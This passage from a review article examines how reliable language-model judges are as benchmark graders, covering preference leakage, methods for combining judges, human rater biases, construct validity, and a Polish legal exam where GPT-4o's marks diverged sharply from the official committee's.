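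Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Models weaker than the judge gained points when they repeated its mistakes, and stronger models lost points when they were right and the judge was wrong. This makes the gap between weaker and stronger models look smaller than it is. A judge that reads an answer's reasoning may correct some of its own errors, so real judges should distort the scores less than this.

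### When the judge's answers train the graded model

Developers often train a model, the "student", on answers that another model wrote. If the model that wrote the answers later judges the student, it may reward the student for sharing its style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three models then judged the students against one another.

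The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same student. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons with Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. The average is 50%, and the win rate under GPT-4o exceeds it by (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. The score is the average of this figure and the equivalent figure for Gemini's student. Both judges see the same two students, so a difference in quality alone would not produce a positive score.

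| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero in the last row don't prove there was no leakage. If GPT-4o and Llama are biased towards the same style, both judges will favour both students equally, and their agreement will hide the bias.

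The effect depended on how the student model was trained. For Mistral-7B with GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% after training on the judges' answers but 5.2% after training on their choices between answers. The score was also lower when the judge was a model related to the teacher rather than the teacher itself: 8.9% for a closely related model and 2.8% for a more distantly related one.

The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier could tell three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of the students' teachers. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, which suggests that style accounts for much of the effect.

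Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's judgments with human labels on answers by older models trained on its output, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing the related model was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate for the other model. An adjustment based on separate examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so choosing a judge from another company does not rule out this problem.

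### Can better ways of combining judges help?

Kohli tried several standard ways of weighting judges' votes. The stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when correct labels helped set the weights.

CARE, the method by Zhao and colleagues, models the shared errors directly. It separates links between particular judges from patterns across the whole panel. It then weights each judge by how closely its scores follow the pattern it treats as quality, usually the strongest one.

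Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with panels of 11 to 20 small open models. On six datasets with numerical scores, its error was on average 12.75% lower than a majority vote's. The 26.8% reduction mentioned earlier was also relative to a majority vote, and CARE beat the best rival method on that dataset by only 8%. Six other datasets had preferences or yes-or-no labels. One version of CARE beat every rival on five of these six, but the version designed for numerical scores did worse than a majority vote on three, so CARE's performance depends on which statistical model it uses.

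*VoirDire* proves that a panel of judges can have the same problem as a single judge, because even unlimited scores cannot always show which shared pattern comes from quality. The method therefore uses edited answers to find the patterns that come from style. It shrinks the judges' scores along those patterns and gives less weight to judges that respond strongly to the edits. On average, it reduced error by 7.4% on six scoring datasets and raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on six others, compared with the best rival in each case.

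The method raised accuracy from 59.6% to 64.6% on Chatbot Arena comparisons, but CARE remained better on a dataset of toxic comments. The judges were again small models, and the researchers used labelled examples to choose the edits and settings. The method can only remove preferences that its edits reveal, although edits to formatting also made the judges less sensitive to added references. It also depends on the edits leaving quality unchanged.

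*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) instead estimates the risk that a panel's verdict is wrong, without using labels. The risk is higher when the judges are uncertain, when one judge departs from what the others' verdicts predict, or when a verdict changes with the order of answers or the rubric. In a hallucination-detection test, the majority was wrong in 19.4% of all cases and in 7.9% of the half with the lowest estimated risk. A simple measure of the judges' uncertainty did almost as well, at 8.1%. Such scores can help evaluators decide which verdicts people should check, but they will miss a mistake that every judge makes confidently regardless of answer order or rubric.

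### What people reward

Human raters have some of the same weaknesses. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers for overall quality and another to mark specific errors. Refusals lowered the quality scores most, while factual errors had much less effect.

The researchers then told models to answer either assertively or cautiously. They checked some of the answers themselves, because the instruction could also have changed how many errors the models made. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the difference was greatest for assertive answers. Across all answers, assertiveness correlated with perceived quality (0.68). The researchers were not neutral experts, but their check makes it hard to attribute the result to assertive answers being more accurate.

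*Style Over Substance* (2023) compared crowdworkers, experts and GPT-4 on answers with planted flaws. All three favoured longer answers, GPT-4 most strongly and the experts least. Crowdworkers did little fact-checking, while experts and GPT-4 caught some but not all errors. GPT-4 also rated answers with several minor factual errors above correct but short ones. The rating gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 65% for the flawed answers.

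Citations can have a similar effect. In *Search Arena* (2025), where people compare answers from models that search the web, citations that didn't support the claim helped an answer almost as much as those that did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also found that evaluators took dense, heavily referenced text as a sign of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

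People don't always show this weakness. In *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that supported the claims. They also rewarded length less than *Search Arena*'s users did, with a coefficient of 0.141 compared with 0.33. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred fewer but more varied citations and penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list. Expertise or the kind of question may explain the difference.

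When judges and people share a preference, a less accurate judge can agree with people more often than a more accurate one. Suppose the longer answer is more accurate in 60% of pairs, and people pick the longer answer 80% of the time, whether or not it is more accurate. A judge that always picks the longer answer agrees with people 80% of the time but is right only 60% of the time. A judge that is always right agrees with people 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time.

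### Do people define quality or measure it?

If a benchmark measures which answers users like, their preferences define quality. A judge that penalises long answers is wrong if users prefer them, even if the penalty seems sensible. But it is hard to decide whose preferences count. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that there is no universal gold standard in human ratings and that disagreement is not just noise. If two groups want different things, the average of their votes may not reflect what either group wants.

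If a benchmark measures whether answers are true, human ratings can be wrong. A fabricated court case is still fabricated even if every rater believes it is real. Here, a judge model with access to court records may be more reliable than human raters who disagree with it.

Helpfulness often depends on both what users like and what is true. A user may like a medical answer because it seems reliable, then reject it after learning that its key source doesn't exist. The first rating shows that the answer was appealing, but it is a poor measure of whether it helped. Evaluators can show raters the evidence and let them rate the answer again. If many change their ratings, the original ones depended on mistaken beliefs about the facts.

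Evaluators can sometimes observe what people do instead of asking for ratings. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had judges predict the results of A/B tests, which show different users different versions of a product. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with one another three to four times as strongly as with the real results. Chance variation in the results probably explains part of this gap, but the judges' agreement was clearly a poor guide to what users would do.

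### Testing judges without human labels

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues proposed testing judges for consistency instead of agreement with people. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question, in both orders. SAGE then measures the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict depends on the order. It also measures the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, which also detects circles such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

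People did poorly on the same test. On complex tasks, their verdicts were inconsistent for 33.2% of pairs, and about 6.5 of the 30 verdicts per question had to change to remove the contradictions. Most of those changes would be needed just to fix the roughly five inconsistent pairs, so circular preferences were probably a smaller problem.

Among 13 models, consistency on SAGE correlated with accuracy on two established benchmarks, with rank correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9, so inconsistency is a useful warning sign that a judge is inaccurate. But one of those benchmarks, LLMBar, relies on human labels, so the case for SAGE depends partly on human judgement. SAGE also cannot detect a stable bias, such as always picking the longer answer.

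## Does a model-graded benchmark measure what its name says?

Developers seldom provide enough evidence to tell whether a benchmark measures what its name says. A judge may give nearly the same marks for correctness, completeness and style, or give high marks for legal reasoning to a text that merely sounds as if a lawyer wrote it. On some questions competent people also disagree about which answer is better, so there may be no single quality for a judge to measure. Even on those questions, some behaviour is bias by any reasonable standard, such as preferring whichever answer comes first.

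### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its developers name. The idea comes from psychology, where Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in a 1955 paper. Psychologists can't check an anxiety questionnaire against a person's true level of anxiety, so they predict patterns that should appear in the scores if the questionnaire does measure anxiety, such as a rise before an exam, and test for them. The same difficulty arises with benchmarks of "helpfulness" or "reasoning".

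In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described two requirements for showing that a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with other ways of measuring the same property. It has discriminant validity if its results don't agree too closely with measures of different properties. If an accuracy benchmark and a writing-style benchmark always give models the same scores, at least one of them probably doesn't measure the property it is named after.

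### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts answered 21 questions about each paper, covering how it defined the property being measured, chose tasks, scored answers and justified its claims.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
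| Defined the property | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a benchmark of a similar property | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used a judge for at least some scores | 17.1% |
| Used only a judge | 3.1% |

Contested properties, such as harmlessness, accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. Most benchmarks (61.2%) were also meant to measure a property with several parts, and the review recommends measuring each part separately. It treats ratings by both people and models as subjective, and recommends that developers report how much the ratings vary as well as their average.

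The shares are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.524. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and it stops in 2024, so judges are probably more common now than the reported 17.1%.

The lack of statistics matters because many reported improvements are small. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) estimates noise floors for benchmarks on which judges score answers from 0 to 5. A gap below the floor is too small to distinguish from noise. The floors ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median improvement in published papers was 0.28. All 17 MT-Bench improvements in the analysis fell below that benchmark's floor.

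Leading models are especially hard to separate in this way. Among ten current frontier models, differences between models accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four question sets. The paper attributes the limit to scoring answers one at a time against a rubric, rather than to using language models as judges. The language models were more self-consistent than human experts.

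### Two properties measured in two ways

Campbell and Fiske proposed testing both of their requirements together with a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. In a hypothetical example, a judge and a group of experts score the same 500 answers for accuracy and for clarity. The table shows the correlation between each pair of score sets, with reliabilities in brackets. A reliability is the correlation between a set of scores and a repeat of the same measurement.

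| | Judge: accuracy | Judge: clarity | Experts: accuracy | Experts: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: accuracy | (0.95) | | | |
| Judge: clarity | 0.80 | (0.95) | | |
| Experts: accuracy | 0.35 | 0.25 | (0.70) | |
| Experts: clarity | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | (0.70) |

The judge's accuracy scores correlate at 0.35 with the experts' accuracy scores, 0.50 with the experts' clarity scores, and 0.80 with the judge's own clarity scores. A benchmark that published these scores as "accuracy" would mostly measure how clear the answers were, or how highly the judge rated them overall.

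Clear answers might be more accurate, but the link seems weak in the experts' scores (a correlation of 0.30). Disagreement among the experts does not explain the result either. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without random error. This raises the 0.35 to 0.35 / √(0.95 × 0.70) = 0.43 and the 0.80 to 0.84.

The second method should differ from the first as much as possible. A second language model is a poor choice because model judges share many errors and biases, which would make their scores agree whether or not they measure the intended quality. If the benchmark is meant to measure accuracy, an answer key or a set of software tests is better.

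A good table doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between two models. Suppose the judge's accuracy scores correlate at 0.80 with the experts', and the judge then adds half a point to every answer from model A. If A wrote 50 of the 500 answers and scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation falls only to about 0.79. Correlating the models' average scores would test comparisons between models more directly, but it needs many models. With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89.

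### The prompt and the scale also matter

The "method" in such a table includes the judge's instructions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges with various prompts and rating scales. The judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, with more than 500 items for each, and marked 600 answers as accurate or inaccurate.

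Changing only the rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. On the accuracy task, more detailed prompts reduced leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching to another model changed leniency by up to 56.1 points. The judges' own accuracy seldom changed much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that judges are broadly trustworthy in aggregate.

Stable accuracy is less reassuring for a benchmark that reports a pass rate, because a lenient judge and a strict one can be equally accurate yet pass very different shares of the answers.

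### Do judges follow their rubrics?

Arena-Hard Auto is a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether judges' overall verdicts on it follow from a rubric with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In response to a single prompt, the judge compared two answers on each criterion, considered how much each criterion should count for that kind of question, and gave an overall verdict.

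The researchers then tried to predict the overall verdict from the five ratings:

verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + … + β₅ × style + error

They also fitted a more flexible version with squares and products of the ratings. If a judge based its verdict on the criteria in a consistent way, one of these equations should predict the verdict well. The table shows the share of variation in verdicts that neither equation explained.

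| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Some of the unexplained variation could come from judges that followed the prompt. A judge might reasonably give most weight to correctness on a coding question and to style on a poem, but these equations use the same weights for every question. The researchers also recorded "no preference" whenever they could not extract a rating or verdict, which would weaken the link between ratings and verdicts for judges that often broke the required format. Neither explanation seems enough to explain a figure near 90%. All four judges are now old, so current ones may follow a rubric much better.

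Scores on different criteria also tended to move together, with a rank correlation above 0.93 for most pairs. Conciseness was less correlated with the others, but it had little influence on the overall verdict. Asking about one criterion at a time changed the scores considerably but kept the models in much the same order, so putting all the criteria in a single prompt was probably not the main cause of the high correlations.

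This could be a halo effect, or the better models may really have been better on nearly every criterion. The study had no expert ratings of the same answers, which would form the half of Campbell and Fiske's table that could help distinguish these two explanations.

Feuer and colleagues also criticise how Arena-Hard Auto turns verdicts into a ranking. The five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the models' scores after that step, which they take as a sign that the ranking method hides uncertainty. Averaging alone could have a similar effect. Suppose 5% of the variation in single verdicts comes from differences between models that the criteria explain, and 26% comes from random error. Averaging over 500 questions reduces the random part to 0.26 / 500 ≈ 0.0005, about a hundredth of the 0.05. The criteria can therefore explain nearly all the variation in scores even when single verdicts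 are very noisy, and this is no evidence that the criteria measure different things.

### An exam with two sets of marks

A professional exam offers an unusual chance to compare a model judge's marks with official ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears public procurement disputes. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on the same case. The official examining committee marked the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, which had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

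| Marks | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions, committee (out of 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o (out of 30) | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| All substance, committee (out of 90) | 30 | 23 | 5 |
| All substance, GPT-4o (out of 90) | 80 | 82 | 77 |
| Language, committee (out of 10) | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Language, GPT-4o (out of 10) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total, committee | 37 | 30 | 8 |
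| Total, GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so all three models failed when the committee graded them and passed comfortably when GPT-4o did. Leniency alone cannot explain the difference, because adding a constant to one set of marks would not produce the other. The committee's totals spanned 29 points and GPT-4o's spanned 5, and the two disagreed about which draft was best.

The two sets of marks were fairly close on language for GPT-4.1 and Claude, but far apart on substance for all three models. GPT-4o gave 86% to 91% of the marks for substance and 80% for language, as if good legal prose were evidence of good law. The drafts also seemed legally valid to the committee at first, and only closer reading revealed irrelevant case law and citations of provisions that don't exist.

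The study's title overstates its evidence, which is three drafts on one case and a judge model from 2024. Three drafts are far too few for meaningful correlations. The committee's standard may also be imperfect, since its comments, as Karp and colleagues report them, seem to conflict over whether the case required one adjudicator or three. But a slip of that kind can't explain a disagreement of 28 marks out of 30 on the use of legal provisions. A "legal reasoning" benchmark graded by this judge would have measured something much closer to legal style.

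### Why a common factor may not be an ability

When some models do well on many benchmarks, people often infer that a general ability explains the scores. Factor analysis is a statistical way of looking for such hidden causes. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors plus error, and finds weights that reproduce the correlations between benchmarks.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied the method to OpenLLM Leaderboard results on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. One factor dominated, and it appeared to reflect model size, which is a design choice rather than an ability, although larger models are usually more able.

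Kearns's alternative predicts a model's abilities from its size, then predicts its scores from those abilities, allowing for measurement error. This removed the dominant factor and, after accounting for complexity, fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws, which describe how performance changes with model size.

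The tasks in that study have fixed answers, so no judge was involved. On model-graded benchmarks, a shared judge could create a dominant factor of its own. Suppose three benchmarks test medical, legal and financial advice, and models' abilities in the three fields are unrelated. The same judge grades all three and gives higher scores to some models because of their style. If this style bias varies as much between models as each ability does, it contributes half the variance of every score, and any two benchmarks correlate at 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Factor analysis would then find the judge's style bias as a single common factor behind all three benchmarks.

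Kearns suggests that combining many benchmarks should improve an estimate of ability even if each one has flaws. That works when the flaws differ between benchmarks, but benchmarks graded by the same judge share its biases. Adding a fourth and fifth benchmark with that judge would only measure those biases more precisely. A better check is to grade some of the benchmarks with answer keys and see whether the common factor still predicts those scores.

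### When several ratings are reasonable

All of these checks compare a judge with some standard, and the hardest objection is that a single standard may not exist. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examine cases in which a rater could reasonably give the same answer more than one rating, such as when it is helpful to an expert but not to a beginner. Most evaluations still make each rater pick one option and treat the most common choice as correct.

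Forcing raters to pick one option loses information that adding more raters cannot restore. Suppose 60% of people call an answer "helpful" and 40% call it "unhelpful". They may firmly disagree, or all of them may find both ratings reasonable and pick one on a slight inclination. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that even error-free forced choices cannot distinguish such cases in general. The remedy is to let raters select every option they find reasonable, or to add an option such as "both".

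The lost information can lead evaluators to choose the wrong judge. Suppose only one of two ratings is reasonable for 60 of 100 answers, and both are reasonable for the other 40. When people must choose one, they rate all 40 "helpful".

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable ratings on the 60 clear answers | 54 | 42 |
| Rating of the 40 ambiguous answers | "Unhelpful" | "Helpful" |
| Agreement with people's forced choices | 54% | 82% |
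| Unreasonable ratings out of 100 | 6 | 18 |

Judge Y's grades match people's far more often than Judge X's, but only because Judge Y resolves ambiguous cases the way people do. Judge X makes a third as many real mistakes as Judge Y.

In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the standard method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with multiple-choice sets of reasonable ratings. This comparison assumes that such sets are the right standard.

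In a toxicity test in the earlier version, which judge did best depended on what raters meant. The human data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" in one option, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". Of five judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's decisions about what to filter most closely when the assumed share was 20% or less, and Mistral Small did when it was 30% or more.

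### Which claims of bias survive?

If several ratings of an answer are reasonable, a judge isn't necessarily biased because it departs from the average human rating. Some readers want detail and others want brevity, so a judge that prefers long answers may share the taste of the readers who want detail. Self-preference is also uncertain when the only evidence is that people or other models rank the judge's answers lower than the judge does, because the judge may write and grade by one legitimate standard while they apply another.

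Claims of bias are much safer when they concern features that no reasonable standard would count. An essay isn't better because it comes first, a set of story ideas isn't better because the prompt describes it as the judge's own selection, and an answer isn't better because someone adds a note saying its author revised it carefully. Any single verdict in these experiments may be defensible, but verdicts that shift systematically with these features are not.

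Errors outside the range of reasonable ratings, such as passing a fabricated court case in a test of accuracy, also remain errors.

A judge can also misrepresent users' preferences even when each of its verdicts is reasonable. Suppose that for every question, 60% of users prefer a detailed answer from model A and 40% prefer a short one from model B. A judge that always sides with the majority gives A a win rate of 100%, although A would win only 60% of users' votes. The ranking is right, but a benchmark that reported 100% as A's popularity would overstate it by 40 percentage points.

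### How developers check their judges

Developers can compare a judge with people on whole rankings or on individual answers. Arena-Hard Auto's developers relied partly on rankings, and reported that theirs correlated strongly with rankings from human votes. A strong correlation is weak evidence that a judge can order closely matched models correctly. Suppose a judge ranks ten models and swaps first with second, third with fourth, and so on. Its rank correlation with the correct order is still 1 − (6 × 10) / (10 × 99) = 0.94.

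Comparing grades for individual answers, as AA-Omniscience did, tests the judge more directly. But a judge that does well on one task may not do well on another. Norman and colleagues found that rankings shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so developers need to validate the judge on the benchmark they will use it for.

Google's guidance from October 2026 asks for more than raw agreement. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, it has three parts:

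- Run the judge several times on the same output and measure how much its scores vary.
- Compare its verdicts with those of human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement.
- Use separate judges for separate criteria, and compare at least two different models on the same output.

The correction for chance matters most when nearly all the outputs are good, because a judge that passes everything then agrees with the experts almost every time. Using a separate judge for each criterion should reduce the halo effect. Repeated runs and agreement between models are weaker checks, because a judge can repeat its mistakes and two models can share them.

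Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, on Chrome for Developers, recommends revising the judge's prompt until its verdicts consistently match a set of human labels, then testing it on new inputs. Without the test on new inputs, the judge would look better than it is, because its prompt can overfit the labelled examples.

A single agreement figure can hide problems even when developers calculate it on new inputs. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on communication criteria than on accuracy criteria, a difference that an average over all criteria would obscure. Developers with expert labels can calculate agreement separately for each criterion and each graded model. If the experts rated two or more properties, the same labels are enough to fill in Campbell and Fiske's table.
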